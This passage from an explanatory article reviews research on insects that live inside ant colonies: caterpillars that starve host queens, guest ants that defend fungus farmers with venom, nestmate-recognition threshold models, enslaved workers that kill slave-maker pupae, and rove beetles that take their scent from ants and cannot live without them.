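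The argument assumes that the guest stays for as long as the colony lasts. In an invented example, one guest takes enough food to raise 10 offspring a year, and its colony lasts ten years. Another takes enough to raise 30 a year, and its colony lasts two. The restrained guest has 100 offspring and the greedy one has 60. But if both guests leave after a year, the greedy one has 30 offspring and the restrained one has 10.

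Caterpillars of the moth *Eublemma albifascia* live in the nests of the African weaver ant, *Oecophylla longinoda*. The ants build these nests with leaves and larval silk, and a colony can have more than 500,000 members. The moth lays its eggs on a nest, and workers carry the hatchlings inside. Dejean and colleagues inspected 205 colonies in Cameroon and Gabon and found the caterpillars in 32, with between 44 and 359 large ones per colony.

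These caterpillars are confined to one colony. The researchers moved 20 to other nests of the same colony, where workers gently pulled them in, and another 20 to foreign colonies, where workers killed them all. The caterpillars still seem to starve their host colony's queen, which suggests that confinement isn't enough to produce restraint.

Workers fed a single caterpillar about 161 times in nine hours of observation, compared with 97 times for a queen in a healthy colony, although each feeding was shorter. The caterpillars also got trophic eggs, which workers lay as food and normally give mostly to the queen. The state of the colonies changed with the number of caterpillars:

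| Colonies | Large caterpillars in each | State of the queen | More than 100 eggs around her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | Normal | 12 of 12 |
| 22 | 44–249 | Looks normal, but lighter where weighed | 3 of 22 |
| 4 | 206–274 | Shrunken abdomen | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | 55–359 | Dead or missing | None |

The three queenless colonies with the fewest caterpillars had many moth cocoons, so they had evidently held more caterpillars earlier. A queen's eggs carry chemicals that stop the workers from reproducing. As she lays fewer eggs, the workers begin to lay unfertilised ones, which become males. The colony uses its remaining resources to raise males and then dies out.

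Most of this evidence consists of snapshots, and Dejean and colleagues did not follow all these colonies from infestation to death. Starvation is a better explanation than the possibility that colonies with failing queens might be easier to infest, because the researchers watched workers neglect the queen while they fed the caterpillars. The caterpillars also take enough food to cause starvation. A full-grown caterpillar weighs as much as about 37 young winged queens, so even 44 caterpillars match the weight of more than 1,600 queens.

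This does the moth little harm because it needs the colony only until it becomes an adult and leaves. The caterpillars also compete with each other. Each cluster has about 108 eggs, and several clusters can end up on one colony, so a caterpillar that ate less would mostly leave more for the others. A guest gains from restraint only if it or its close relatives will need the colony later and will get much of what it leaves.

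This version of the argument fits some other guests better. A parasitic *Lasius* queen destroys the host's line but needs its workers only until her own can replace them. *Lomechusoides* beetles change colonies several times as adults, so they too should have little reason to spare any one colony. Erich Wasmann found misshapen workers and far fewer winged ants in colonies with these beetles, and Hölldobler and colleagues suspect the colonies' larvae were starving. But the entomologist Horace Donisthorpe, who had less data, could not confirm the link between the beetle's larvae and the misshapen workers.

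### Guest ants that defend their hosts

Guests that stay for life should have the strongest reason to keep the host colony alive. *Megalomyrmex symmetochus* is a small ant that founds its own colonies, with a queen and workers, inside the nests of *Sericomyrmex amabilis*, a fungus-farming ant in Panama, and each guest colony stays with one host colony for life. In observations from 1925, cited on the University of Utah page on these ants, guest colonies often had no more than 40 or 50 members, and the guest queen usually sat within two centimetres of the host queen.

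The guests eat the fungus but don't help farm it. They also eat some of the hosts' larvae and bite the wings off young host queens, which then stay and work in the garden. Shik, Consilio and colleagues (2018), in *The farming ant Sericomyrmex amabilis nutritionally manages its fungal symbiont*, found that colonies with guests had smaller and less nutritious gardens, less brood, and workers in poorer condition. Hosts in these colonies gathered more material for the garden, and it contained more protein. The harm appeared manageable from one season to the next.

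That field comparison alone can't rule out that guests get into weak colonies more easily, but an experiment with a related guest, *M. adamsae*, helps. In *Fitness consequences of nest infiltration by the mutualist-exploiter Megalomyrmex adamsae*, Adams, Shah and colleagues (2012) introduced the parasite into young laboratory colonies of another fungus farmer. These colonies ended up with fewer workers, fewer winged ants and less fungus than the controls, but their queens survived about as well.

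On these figures, the guests are parasites. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 12*, from the standard book by Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, calls true cooperation between ant species "rare or nonexistent" and says nobody had verified a case that benefited both species. But Rachelle Adams and colleagues published a possible exception in *PNAS* in 2013, after letting a raiding ant, *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, into a nest with guests.

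The raiders take over fungus farmers' nests and eat the larvae. *Sericomyrmex* workers have mostly lost their stings, and they tend to hide or play dead. The guests instead came up to the top of the garden and fought. They raise their stings and release venom into the air, which kills some raiders and leaves others so confused that they attack one another (Yong 2013, *Mercenary Ants Protect Farmers With Chemical Weapons*).

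Overpowering one raider took two guests or at least eight hosts. In small test colonies, a pair of raiders killed 70% of the hosts on average when there were no guests and 10% when there were six. Raiders that could smell two nests through a mesh were more likely to choose the one without guests.

Whether hosting pays therefore depends on how often raiders come. If p is the chance of a raid over some period, D the loss in a raid without guests, d the loss with them, and c the ordinary cost of keeping them, a colony does better with guests when

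p × (D − d) > c

With the laboratory figures, D − d is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the guests do harm equivalent to losing 6% of the workers, hosting them is a net benefit when the chance of a raid is above 10%. If the harm is equivalent to losing 30%, the chance has to be above 50%. Both harm figures are invented. The guests' smell may also prevent some raids, and a real raid can wipe out an undefended nest. Both of these would make hosting worthwhile at a lower risk.

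Guests live in more than 80% of *S. amabilis* nests, but a similar guest lives in fewer than 6% of the nests of another farming ant, *Trachymyrmex zeteki*. Yong expects raiders to trouble the second species less. Even if that is true, the difference would be hard to interpret. Guests could be common simply because they are good at getting in, or because colonies without them have died in raids.

The same venom may also limit fighting inside the nest. *Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict with social hosts using venom signaling* (Boot, Sozanski and colleagues, 2026) describes staged encounters between one guest and five host workers that had never lived with guests. The hosts started most of the aggression, according to the summary in *Data and code from: Guest-ant social parasites avoid conflict* (Boot and Sozanski, 2026). The guests released venom into the air more often than they stung,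 and usually earlier in the encounter. This could end a fight if the hosts backed down. Established colonies generally live together peacefully for years, so these fights are better evidence of how the two species first settle in than of their daily life.

Of the harms the guests do, the damage to the young queens is the hardest to weigh against their defence of the colony. A colony that survives a raid gains little in evolutionary terms if its young queens can't fly off to found their own colonies, although it can still produce males. The guests benefit from the defence either way, because they lose their home if the host colony dies. To find out whether the hosts benefit too, researchers would have to count the winged queens and males that leave colonies with and without guests over many years, both where raiders are common and where they are rare.

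## Being detected, and why colonies do not shut every outsider out

Guest ants can end a fight with venom, but most guests have no weapon that strong, and few can count on going unnoticed. Parmentier and colleagues found that ants eventually noticed every ant-nest silverfish tested, including those whose scent fairly closely matched the ants' own, and responded with mild to moderate aggression. An ant that notices a guest may chase it, snap at it, try to sting it, or seize it by a leg or antenna. A guest that has been seized can't run away, so it needs some other defence.

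### Armour, speed and hiding

The guests of *Eciton* army ants that von Beeren and colleagues tested in Costa Rica for their 2021 study have several defences against attack. Clown beetles, such as the one that rides on a worker's waist, are slow but have thick, rounded shells. They pull their head and legs into hollows in the body, which leaves an ant almost nothing to grip. Adult *Vatesus* rove beetles and the silverfish *Trichatelura manni* run fast and are shaped like a teardrop, with plates that spread sideways over the head and most of the legs, so an ant's jaws tend to slip off.

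Scuttle flies are tiny, with very long legs, and dodge in a stop-and-go zigzag, often before an ant has touched them. Unlike the *Tetradonia* beetles, the rove beetle *Proxenobius borgmeieri* was too big to hide in the test boxes, so it ran. It also bent its abdomen towards attackers, possibly to release a repellent. Many of its relatives have a gland in the abdomen that produces irritants. *Vatesus* larvae have long bristles all over the body, which may keep the ants' jaws away.

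Hiding also depends on the nest. Most guests of mound-building wood ants don't match their hosts' scent, perhaps because the haystack-like mounds have many gaps to hide in.

### Which guests army ants attack

Von Beeren and colleagues wanted to know whether a guest's size, shape or scent best predicts attack. They tested 314 guests of 29 species from colonies of six *Eciton* species. They put each guest in a box with 300 to 400 workers and some brood from its own colony. After giving it a minute to settle, an observer recorded its every contact with an ant for three minutes. For some of the beetles, the researchers instead tripled one-minute counts from their 2018 study. They also weighed nearly all the guests and compared their scent with that of the colony's average worker.

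Attacks were rare. Of 18,036 contacts, 988 were aggressive, or about 5%, and no guest died. A statistical model then tested which traits predicted the aggressive share of a guest's contacts:

| Trait | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry weight | 41.1 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| Body shape | 34.5 | 4 | < 0.001 |
| Scent match | 0.003 | 1 | 0.958 |
| Scent match, depending on shape | 21.3 | 4 | < 0.001 |

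The raw counts give a better idea of the effect's size than chi-squared, which measures the strength of the evidence. Ants attacked 5 of the 55 guests that weighed less than 0.30 milligrams and 40 of the 51 that weighed more than 3 milligrams. Small guests also tended to meet fewer ants, which exaggerates this contrast, but weight still has a clear effect in the model, which accounts for the number of contacts.

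The averages for a few guests show how poorly scent alone predicts attack. The scent column uses dissimilarity, so 0 is a perfect match:

| Guest | Shape | Dry weight (mg) | Scent dissimilarity | Aggressive contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ecitophya simulans*, rove beetle | Like an ant | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0% |
| *Vatesus* species, adult | Armoured | 4.39 | 0.09 | 19% |
| Same *Vatesus* species, larva | Larval | 1.76 | 0.46 | 1% |
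| *Nymphister kronaueri*, clown beetle | Armoured | 0.74 | 0.14 | 1% |
| *Tetradonia laticeps*, rove beetle | Ordinary rove beetle | 0.48 | 0.62 | 23% |
| *Ecituncula tarsalis*, scuttle fly | Fly | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0% |

Larvae of the *Vatesus* beetle match the ants' scent much less closely than adult beetles do, yet the ants hardly ever attack them. The larvae carry very little hydrocarbon, so they may be chemically insignificant.

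Scent still matters for some guests. Among beetles with the ordinary rove beetle shape, those whose scent more closely matched the ants' met less aggression, as expected. Among armoured guests, those with a closer match met more aggression, and von Beeren and colleagues have no explanation for this. Ants rarely attacked guests of the other three shapes, whatever their scent. The finding that scent had almost no effect overall therefore hides two opposite trends.

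The evidence on shape is weaker than it looks from the numbers. All the guests with a fly's shape were scuttle flies, and all the larvae were *Vatesus*, so any other trait shared within each group could explain how ants treat its members. Only the armoured shape occurred in unrelated groups, but many armoured guests run when an ant touches them, and running may provoke attacks because prey and intruders also run.

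All these guests had also been living with the ants long enough to pick up their scent, so the study can't show how much scent matters when a guest first enters a colony. A newcomer whose scent matched badly might die before anyone could collect it.

### What a stricter rule would cost

A stricter acceptance threshold would keep out more guests, but it would also lead ants to attack more nestmates. In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) review a theory of this trade-off that their co-author H. Kern Reeve published in 1989. Reeve wrote about recognition within a species. Applying his approach to guests requires extending it to encounters between species, as Liebert and Starks (2004) do in *The action component of recognition systems*.

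A simple version of the theory compares the average cost of mistakes under different rules:

expected cost per encounter = p·a·A + (1 − p)·r·R

Here p is the share of encounters that are with outsiders. A is the chance that a worker accepts an outsider, and a is the harm that mistake does to the colony. R is the chance that she rejects a nestmate, and r is the harm that does. The best rule has the lowest total harm.

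In an invented example, accepting an outsider does 10 units of harm and rejecting a nestmate does 1. Under a strict rule, workers accept 5% of outsiders and reject 4% of nestmates. Under a lenient rule, they accept 60% of outsiders but reject only 0.5% of nestmates.

| Share of encounters with outsiders | Cost of the strict rule | Cost of the lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.001 + 0.040 = 0.041 | 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.017 |
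| 5% | 0.025 + 0.038 = 0.063 | 0.300 + 0.005 = 0.305 |

When outsiders are rare, the lenient rule does less than half as much total harm as the strict one, even though it lets in most outsiders and each one let in does ten times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. Nearly every ant a worker meets is a nestmate, so even a low rate of mistaken rejections adds up. When one encounter in 20 is with an outsider, the strict rule is far better. The two rules do equal harm when about one encounter in 158 is with an outsider.

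So rarity protects a guest, but a rare species could lose this protection if workers can't tell it apart from a common guest species. The protection depends on how often workers meet outsiders rather than how many there are, so a guest that hides weakens it less than one that keeps approaching ants. Doing little harm also protects a guest. If accepting an outsider did only 1 unit of harm instead of 10, the lenient rule would remain better until about 6% of encounters were with outsiders.

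But a lenient rule doesn't make any single guest safe. If each worker independently had a 60% chance of accepting it, the guest would get past ten workers only about 0.6% of the time. Real workers are less random and less alike than this calculation assumes. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* discusses experiments in which each weaver ant responded consistently to the same scent, but ants from the same colony differed from one another. A colony therefore has many thresholds, and a guest that one worker accepts may still need its armour when it meets the next.

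### How well the theory holds up

Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's, of which 45 used the theory to make a prediction. The results agreed with the prediction in about 80% of these, agreed in part in 11% and disagreed in 9%. That is a good record, though probably slightly inflated, because studies that find what they expected are easier to publish. One of the supporting studies found that honeybees accepted both nestmates and strangers more often when nectar was plentiful and robbing did less harm.

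Lorenzi found that *Polistes biglumis* paper wasps that share their nest with the low-scent parasite *P. atrimandibularis* accepted more intruders and also rejected more nestmates. These hosts meet more wasps that aren't relatives, which should have made them stricter. But a change of threshold should reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other, so the hosts seem to have become worse at telling wasps apart. Scharf and colleagues suspect that the parasite manipulates them.

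Recognition can also improve. *Postural analysis reveals persistent changes in paper wasp foundress behavioral state* cites an experiment in which carpenter ants that smelled alarm pheromone made fewer mistakes of both kinds. A colony might therefore get better at catching guests without attacking more nestmates, at least for a while.

If better recognition is possible, it is puzzling that hosts don't evolve more of it. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, offer an answer in the form of a game with three players. In an ant nest, these would be the worker doing the checking, a genuine nestmate and a guest. The worker and the nestmate put effort into correct recognition, and the guest puts effort into preventing it. At the stable outcome,

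chance of correct recognition = 1 / (1 + jk)

where k is how much the guest gains from a mistake, divided by how much the nestmate gains from correct recognition. The other term, j, is how often a guest finds itself in such a three-way situation, divided by how often a nestmate does. If both ratios are 1, recognition succeeds half the time. If the guest has twice as much at stake and is in this situation five times as often, recognition succeeds in only 1/11 of cases, or about 9%.

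These invented numbers are probably in the right direction for many guests. A guest always lives among the ants and may die if they recognise it, whereas many nestmates rarely or never compete with a guest. The formula doesn't include the checking worker's own stake. She puts in more effort when she has more at stake, but in the model the nestmate then reduces its effort by just enough to cancel this out.

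Sheehan and Reeve mention that their model could apply to recognition of nestmates, but most of their worked cases involve birds, such as parents that raise cuckoos. The model also leaves out relatedness, a serious omission for ants because a worker and its nestmate usually share many genes. The model is a plausible explanation for why poor recognition can last, but nobody has tested it on ant guests.

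### Enslaved workers that kill their captors' young

Hosts can also act after a parasite has got in, as when nurses kill large blue caterpillars that end up in the wrong nest. A more surprising example comes from *Temnothorax americanus*, a slave-making ant of eastern North America that older papers call *Protomognathus americanus*. *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles* reports that its nests average only about five slave-maker workers, compared with about 50 workers in a host nest. As in other slave-making ants, workers stolen as brood raise the slave-makers' young.

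Achenbach and Foitzik (2009), in *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion*, found that enslaved *Temnothorax* workers, which raise the slave-makers' brood, killed two-thirds of the female pupae. Yong (2009), in *The rebellion of the ant slaves*, reports that the study covered 88 slave-maker colonies and that 83% of queen pupae died, but only 3% of male pupae. In about 30% of cases, several workers pulled a healthy pupa apart. In another 53%, they carried it out of the nest chamber and left it to die. In the enslaved species' own nests, only 3–10% of pupae died.

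A larger study followed 324 colonies, some belonging to the slave-makers and some to the host *T. longispinosus*. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Slave rebellion is widespread in ants* (2012), 27% of slave-maker pupae survived in West Virginia, 49% in New York and 58% in Ohio, compared with 85% of host pupae in free nests. A manuscript of the study, Pamminger, Leingärtner and colleagues (2012), *Geographic distribution of the anti-parasite trait "slave rebellion"*, gives 33% for West Virginia and 54% for Ohio. Male pupae did not survive better than workers in this study, so the first study's result for males may not hold generally.

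The slave-makers' young probably die as pupae rather than as larvae because the workers can recognise them only at that stage. The larvae have no distinctive scent, but the pupae have hydrocarbons typical of their species. Poor care is an unlikely explanation, since more than 95% of the larvae survive until they pupate, even though larvae need feeding and pupae don't.

A more serious concern is that researchers had seen enslaved workers kill brood only in the laboratory, as Czechowski and Godzińska (2014) point out in *Enslaved ants*. They quote James Trager, who watched colonies of *Polyergus*, another slave-making ant, last for years in the wild but found that their host workers "almost always rebel" in captivity. Pamminger and colleagues answer that wild *T. americanus* nests are unusually small and produce few young per worker. Brood killing would explain this, but so might other things.

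### How such a defence could evolve

Enslaved *T. longispinosus* workers don't seem to reproduce while they live with the slave-makers. They also can't go home, because they left as larvae or pupae and now smell of the slave-makers. In 1981 Gladstone used similar reasoning to argue that natural selection could not favour any defence by ants already enslaved, since a worker with no offspring would gain nothing by resisting.

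The reply is that her relatives might benefit. Fewer slave-maker pupae mean fewer raiders the next year, which helps nearby nests, and ants in some of those nests may share genes with the enslaved workers. Pamminger, Foitzik and colleagues (2012) tested this argument with a model and genetic data in *Oh sister, where art thou?*

The model compares how long host nests last with and without a gene for rebellion. If carrying the gene reduces a nest's productivity by a fraction c, the gene spreads when

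(1 − c) × (lifetime with the gene / lifetime without it) > 1

If the gene for rebellion lowers a nest's rate of reproduction by 10%, nests with the gene have to last at least 11% longer to make up for it. Rebellion helps most when raids are moderately common, because it only helps if slave-makers take brood from one nest in a related group and another nest in that group survives to benefit.

The genetic data came from 683 enslaved workers and 1,181 free ones. From the number of raids and the density of host nests, the researchers estimated that a slave-maker colony raids within only about 1.3 metres in New York and 1.0 metre in West Virginia. They then compared the relatedness of enslaved workers to free nests inside and outside that range:

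| Site | Free nests within raiding range | Free nests farther away | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| West Virginia | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.001 |

A relatedness of zero means no more closely related than ants picked at random, so the enslaved workers are only slightly related to the nests they might protect. Among free nests, close neighbours were more related to each other, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out pairs that probably belonged to the same colony. The relatives that benefit therefore probably live in other nests of the enslaved workers' original colony, since one colony often occupies several acorns or twigs at once.

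In the model, using the researchers' estimate of the number of related nests, rebellion can spread if it reduces fitness by about 10% or less, depending on the other assumptions. They don't claim that this figure is accurate, and nobody has found a gene for rebellion. Dirk Metzler, a member of the team, later led a more detailed simulation, *The influence of space and time on the evolution of altruistic defence* (Metzler, Jordan and colleagues, 2016). In a news report on that work, *The evolution of altruistic defense in enslaved ants* (2016), he warns that simple explanations "can be misleading" because the details of how nests interact matter. The family benefit is still the best explanation, but the evidence shows only that it could work. A direct test would be to remove slave-maker pupae from some wild nests and count the raids on their neighbours the following year.

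The loss of host pupae may come from the same trade-off as in Reeve's theory. Workers strict enough to kill many foreign pupae might also kill some of their own by mistake. In West Virginia, where the fewest slave-maker pupae survived, only 75% of host pupae survived in free nests, compared with 93% in Ohio. This fits the trade-off, but only 31 colonies came from West Virginia, and three sites are too few to establish a link.

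Some enslaved ants may also escape. Czechowski and Godzińska describe a *Polyergus* colony in Poland whose enslaved *Formica fusca* workers spread into small nests nearby. The slave-makers carried up to 3,000 of them back in one afternoon. The next year, *Polyergus* raiders found at least six more *F. fusca* nests a few metres away, some with brood, and the raiders and residents soon stopped fighting, as if they knew each other's scent. Czechowski and Godzińska think it very likely that the residents were escaped workers who had adopted queens of their own species. But an adopted queen need not be a relative, so escaping might do little to pass on the workers' own genes.

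## Why the most successful guests cannot leave

An enslaved *Formica* worker that escapes can live in another nest of her own species, but some of the guests that ants accept most fully have nowhere else to go. They die within a few days if they lose contact with ants. The clearest case is *Sceptobius lativentris*, a flightless rove beetle from southern California. *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22* (Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues, 2026) traced the beetle's dependence to how it gets its scent.

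### From egg to nest

The beetle's host is the velvety tree ant, *Liometopum occidentale*, whose colonies have about a million aggressive workers. The female beetle lays her eggs in damp soil at a nest entrance. Each egg fills her abdomen and contains enough food for the larva to complete its development without eating. The larva pupates in the soil while the ants walk above it. After roughly two weeks, a pale, soft adult emerges.

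Until then the beetle makes its own hydrocarbons, which presumably keep it from drying out. A new adult carries 31 compounds, nearly all of which also occur on the ants, while one that has settled in the nest carries 73 and about ten times as much wax.

Soon after emerging as an adult, the beetle stops making hydrocarbons. Naragon and colleagues measured the activity of the gene for CYP4G, the enzyme that carries out the last step of hydrocarbon production. The gene's activity was highest when the adult emerged, fell to about 30% of that level within three days and later dropped almost to nothing. Genes for earlier steps also became less active. The genes are intact, presumably because the larvae and pupae still need them.

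Meanwhile the beetle looks for an ant. It climbs onto the ant's back, grips her antennae in its jaws and scrapes its feet over her body and then over its own. Its feet have dense bristles, which its free-living relatives lack and which probably help transfer the wax. Because the beetle emerged at a nest entrance, this first ant probably belongs to the colony where the beetle's mother lived.

Grooming gives the beetle its host colony's current scent. Once a beetle has settled in, its scent differs no more from the average worker's than the workers' own scents do, by the Bray–Curtis measure. The ants feed the beetle mouth to mouth, and it also eats their eggs and larvae.

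### Three beetles with the same host

Two other rove beetles live with the velvety tree ant, but neither gets as far into the colony:

| | *Platyusa sonomae* | *Liometoxenus newtonarum* | *Sceptobius lativentris* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it mostly lives | Nest entrances and trails | Nest entrances and trails | Inside the nest |
| Food | Adult workers | Adult workers | Eggs, larvae and food from workers |
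| Behaviour towards ants | Avoids them and calms them with a secretion | Crawls under them and rubs its back on them | Climbs onto them and grooms them |
| Source of its scent | Makes it | Probably makes some and takes some | Takes it from ants |
| Match with the ants | Rough | Closer | As close as a nestmate's |

The three beetles last shared an ancestor about 89 million years ago. That ancestor probably lived without ants, so each line started living with them separately.

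To find out where the scent comes from, Naragon and colleagues used the fact that carbon has two stable forms, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13. The proportion of the two in an animal's wax varies with its diet. Chemists express it as

δ¹³C = (R of the sample / R of a standard − 1) × 1,000

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. If a beetle takes a compound from ants, that compound should have the same δ¹³C on both animals.

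The researchers could measure three compounds that *Platyusa* shares with the ants. All three values differed from the ants' by about 5 parts per thousand, so the beetle almost certainly makes the compounds itself. In *Sceptobius*, they measured five compounds, and all five values overlapped with the ants'. This result is less conclusive on its own, because *Sceptobius* eats ant brood and food that the ants regurgitate, so wax it made itself might contain similar carbon.

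A deuterium label, like the one in the silverfish experiment, gives clearer evidence. Each labelled ant spent 24 hours in a small arena with one beetle. *Sceptobius* took up a significant amount of the label. *Platyusa* took up almost none, as did *Dalotia coriaria*, a free-living rove beetle that the team used for comparison.

Videos from the arenas fit this result. *Sceptobius* spent more than 30% of the time in contact with the ant, while *Platyusa* spent less than 5%, about as little as *Dalotia*.

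*Platyusa* doesn't need contact with ants. In the laboratory it completed its life cycle without them, eating dead fruit flies, and its scent changed only slightly. When the researchers blocked its CYP4G gene, it had less hydrocarbon on its body.

Naragon (2025), in *Cuticular Hydrocarbons in Myrmecophiles are a Mechanism of Symbiotic Entrenchment*, concludes that how accurately each beetle matches the ants determines how far it gets into the nest. This is plausible, but three species are too few to establish it. As with the army ant beetles, the close match could also partly result from being accepted.

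### A beetle with the wrong scent

*Sceptobius* also grooms *Platyusa*, which carries the same compounds as the ants in somewhat different proportions, plus a few of its own. Naragon and colleagues used this habit to change the scent of settled *Sceptobius* beetles. They put each treated beetle in a vial with seven or eight *Platyusa* for two hours and kept control beetles in empty vials. Each beetle then spent five minutes with three ants from its own colony.

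The researchers scored the ants' behaviour with this index:

aggression = (F + 2B) / (F + 2B + N)

F is the number of times an ant opened its jaws in threat, B is the number of bites, and N is the number of contacts with neither. In an invented example with two threats, four bites and four peaceful contacts, the index is 10/14, or about 0.71. An index of 0 means no contact was aggressive, and 1 means every contact was.

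Grooming *Platyusa* moved the beetles' scent outside the ants' normal range, and the ants attacked these beetles repeatedly. The researchers calculated that adding a newly emerged beetle's own scent to a settled adult's would change the blend by nearly as much. They conclude that a *Sceptobius* that kept making its own scent inside the nest would be at a serious disadvantage.

This evidence is good but indirect, because nobody has restarted wax production in an adult. Also, the control beetles had spent their two hours alone, so some other substance from *Platyusa* could have helped provoke the ants. Coating settled beetles with wax from newly emerged ones would be a more direct test.

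### A beetle without ants

Naragon and colleagues also kept *Sceptobius* in damp boxes, with or without ants. The beetles with ants survived long term, and those without died over 12 to 72 hours. By then they had almost no hydrocarbons left. The little that remained resembled the ants' scent rather than a young beetle's, so the isolated adults had apparently not resumed making their own.

To see how much the loss of wax matters, the researchers compared *Sceptobius* with *Dalotia* in dry air:

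| Beetles kept in dry air without ants | Time until half had died |
| --- | --- |
| Normal *Dalotia* | About 28 hours |
| *Dalotia* with its CYP4G gene blocked | About 5 hours |
| *Sceptobius* that had groomed ants beforehand | Within 12 hours |

Adding ant wax made both the wax-deprived *Dalotia* and the isolated *Sceptobius* live moderately longer. Damp air roughly doubled the survival of *Sceptobius*, to about the level of normal *Dalotia* in dry air.

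These results indicate that water loss is a major cause of death. It may not be the only one, since isolated beetles, which also had no ants to feed them, still died within three days at 90–95% humidity.

### The trap

The two experiments suggest what would happen to a *Sceptobius* that reverted to one of its ancestors' traits:

| | Seeks out ants and grooms them | Has no attraction to ants |
| --- | --- | --- |
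| Makes no scent as an adult | Ants accept it, and it stays waxed | It dries out |
| Makes its own scent as an adult | Ants attack it | It might live freely |

The beetle's descendants would have to change both traits to get from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and changing either one alone is deadly. Naragon and colleagues call this a Catch-22. The genetic term is reciprocal sign epistasis, which here means that each trait is useful with the other but harmful without it.

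To illustrate the odds with invented numbers, if one beetle in a million regained its own scent and one in a million independently lost its attraction to ants, only one in a trillion would have both changes. Caltech's account of the research, *Beetles Go Stealth Mode to Infiltrate Ant Societies*, puts the chance of both happening at once at "close to zero". A beetle with both changes would still be flightless.

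"Irreversible" covers two claims here. The individual beetle's inability to restart production is a direct finding, but the claim that its descendants can never return to living freely is an inference from the trap.

A beetle might avoid both dangers by resuming wax production only after some hours away from ants. Naragon and colleagues suggest that settled adults are so rarely apart from ants that natural selection has not preserved this ability. That would explain why the beetles lack it now, but they might still be able to evolve it, since the genes for making wax work earlier in life.

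The family tree gives the researchers' view some independent support. Several other groups of rove beetles in the same subfamily live among ants, groom the ants or are groomed by them, and die quickly in isolation. None of these groups is known to have produced a free-living species.

*Platyusa* still seems able to leave the ants. Its scent does it no harm away from them, so a *Platyusa* that lost interest in ants could presumably live like other rove beetles.

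### How the trap may have evolved

If both traits are deadly alone, it is hard to see how *Sceptobius* acquired them one at a time. Naragon and colleagues propose a sequence in which neither had to appear suddenly:

1. An ancestor that made a roughly ant-like scent and could calm workers, as *Platyusa* does, began to live at the edge of the colony.
2. Its descendants came into closer contact with ants, perhaps by rubbing against them as *Liometoxenus* does, and got part of their wax that way. (*Liometoxenus* also releases a vapour that seems to intoxicate the workers.)
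3. Once ants supplied enough wax, mutations that reduced the adult beetle's own production did little harm and could spread by chance.
4. Production eventually stopped in adults, and the beetle could no longer do without ants.

On this account, the scent of the newly emerged adult is a remnant from before the last step.

This sequence is conjecture, as the researchers say. *Platyusa* and *Liometoxenus* are living species from separate lines, not ancestors of *Sceptobius*. They show that the intermediate ways of life are possible, but not that *Sceptobius* went through them. The last step may also have involved natural selection as well as chance. If a beetle's own wax spoiled the match, selection could have favoured beetles that made less of it.

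### Could the beetle change hosts?

A guest that can't live without ants might still be able to switch to another ant species. Tests in *Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis* (Wagner, Wong and colleagues, 2025) found that the beetle *S. lativentris* is hardly selective, even though collectors have found it in the wild only with the velvety tree ant, which had suggested a strong adaptation to that ant's scent.

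The researchers first tested what makes the beetle groom. It groomed dead ants but ignored those washed thoroughly with solvent. It also groomed the two other beetles that smell like the host. It therefore responds to the hydrocarbons.

The researchers then gave it workers of other ant species for two hours at a time. They had to hamper the foreign ants' jaws, because otherwise the more distantly related species killed most beetles within 30 minutes. With its own host, the beetle usually groomed for more than half of the trial. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the median:

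| Foreign ant | Share of the trial spent grooming |
| --- | --- |
| *Liometopum luctuosum*, a close relative of the host | 55–82% |
| *Liometopum apiculatum*, another close relative | 7–32% |
| *Pogonomyrmex* | 4–27% |
| *Formica* | 4–21% |
| *Veromessor* | 3–19% |

The last three belong to ant lineages that split from the host's about 95 to 100 million years ago. The beetle spent clearly less time on them than on its host, so Wagner's remark in Caltech's account that "Really any ant will do" slightly overstates how indiscriminate it is. But the ants' reactions may explain much of the difference. When beetles could choose between a live host worker and a live foreign one, they slightly preferred the host, and this preference disappeared when both ants were dead.

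Grooming also gave the beetle the foreign ants' scent. After 24 hours with *L. luctuosum*, its scent matched theirs almost perfectly, and beetles that had joined *L. luctuosum* colonies went on living there.

The beetle is no more selective about trails. Wagner and colleagues let a host colony lay a trail around obstacles for 12 hours, then removed the ants and the obstacles. A lone beetle still followed the trail. On trails painted in a circle, beetles often kept going for tens or hundreds of metres. They also followed trails of *L. luctuosum* and, given a choice, took the more concentrated trail, whichever species it came from. They ignored the trails of the ant *Linepithema humile*, which uses different compounds.

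Trails let the beetle leave the nest while staying among the ants. It can probably reach other colonies of its host this way, because workers from distant colonies show little aggression towards one another.

### Why it stays with one host

Wagner and colleagues built a computer model to find out what else could keep the beetle with a single ant species. Simulated beetles leave a host colony and wander over a grid that also contains a colony of another species. They lose wax at a fixed rate, replenish it if they manage to groom an ant, and die when it runs out. The rate also represents any unknown ways isolation kills them. A foreign ant is more likely to kill a beetle if the beetle's scent is very different from its own and the beetle carries a lot of wax.

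The outcome depended on distance and on the difference in scent:

| | Foreign ants smell similar | Foreign ants smell very different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nests close together | Some beetles switch | Foreign ants kill the beetles |
| Nests far apart | Beetles die on the way | Beetles die on the way |

Distance matters so much because a beetle without a trail wanders. In a random walk with steps of length s, a beetle typically walks a total of about d²/s to get a straight-line distance d from where it started. If each step were 10 centimetres, an invented figure, the beetle would walk about 160 metres to get 4 metres away and about 640 metres to get 8 metres away.

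The researchers then tested the model with real insects. In a zigzag maze, the shortest route from one host colony to another was about 4 metres. None of the 12 beetles reached the other colony, although they typically walked more than 100 metres, and most died less than a metre from where they started.

In a second arena, where ants and beetles could mix freely, distantly related ants killed all the beetles within hours. *L. luctuosum* was much less aggressive towards the beetles. In one trial with 20 host ants and 250 *L. luctuosum*, the *L. luctuosum* killed every host ant, but all the beetles survived and joined the *L. luctuosum* colony.

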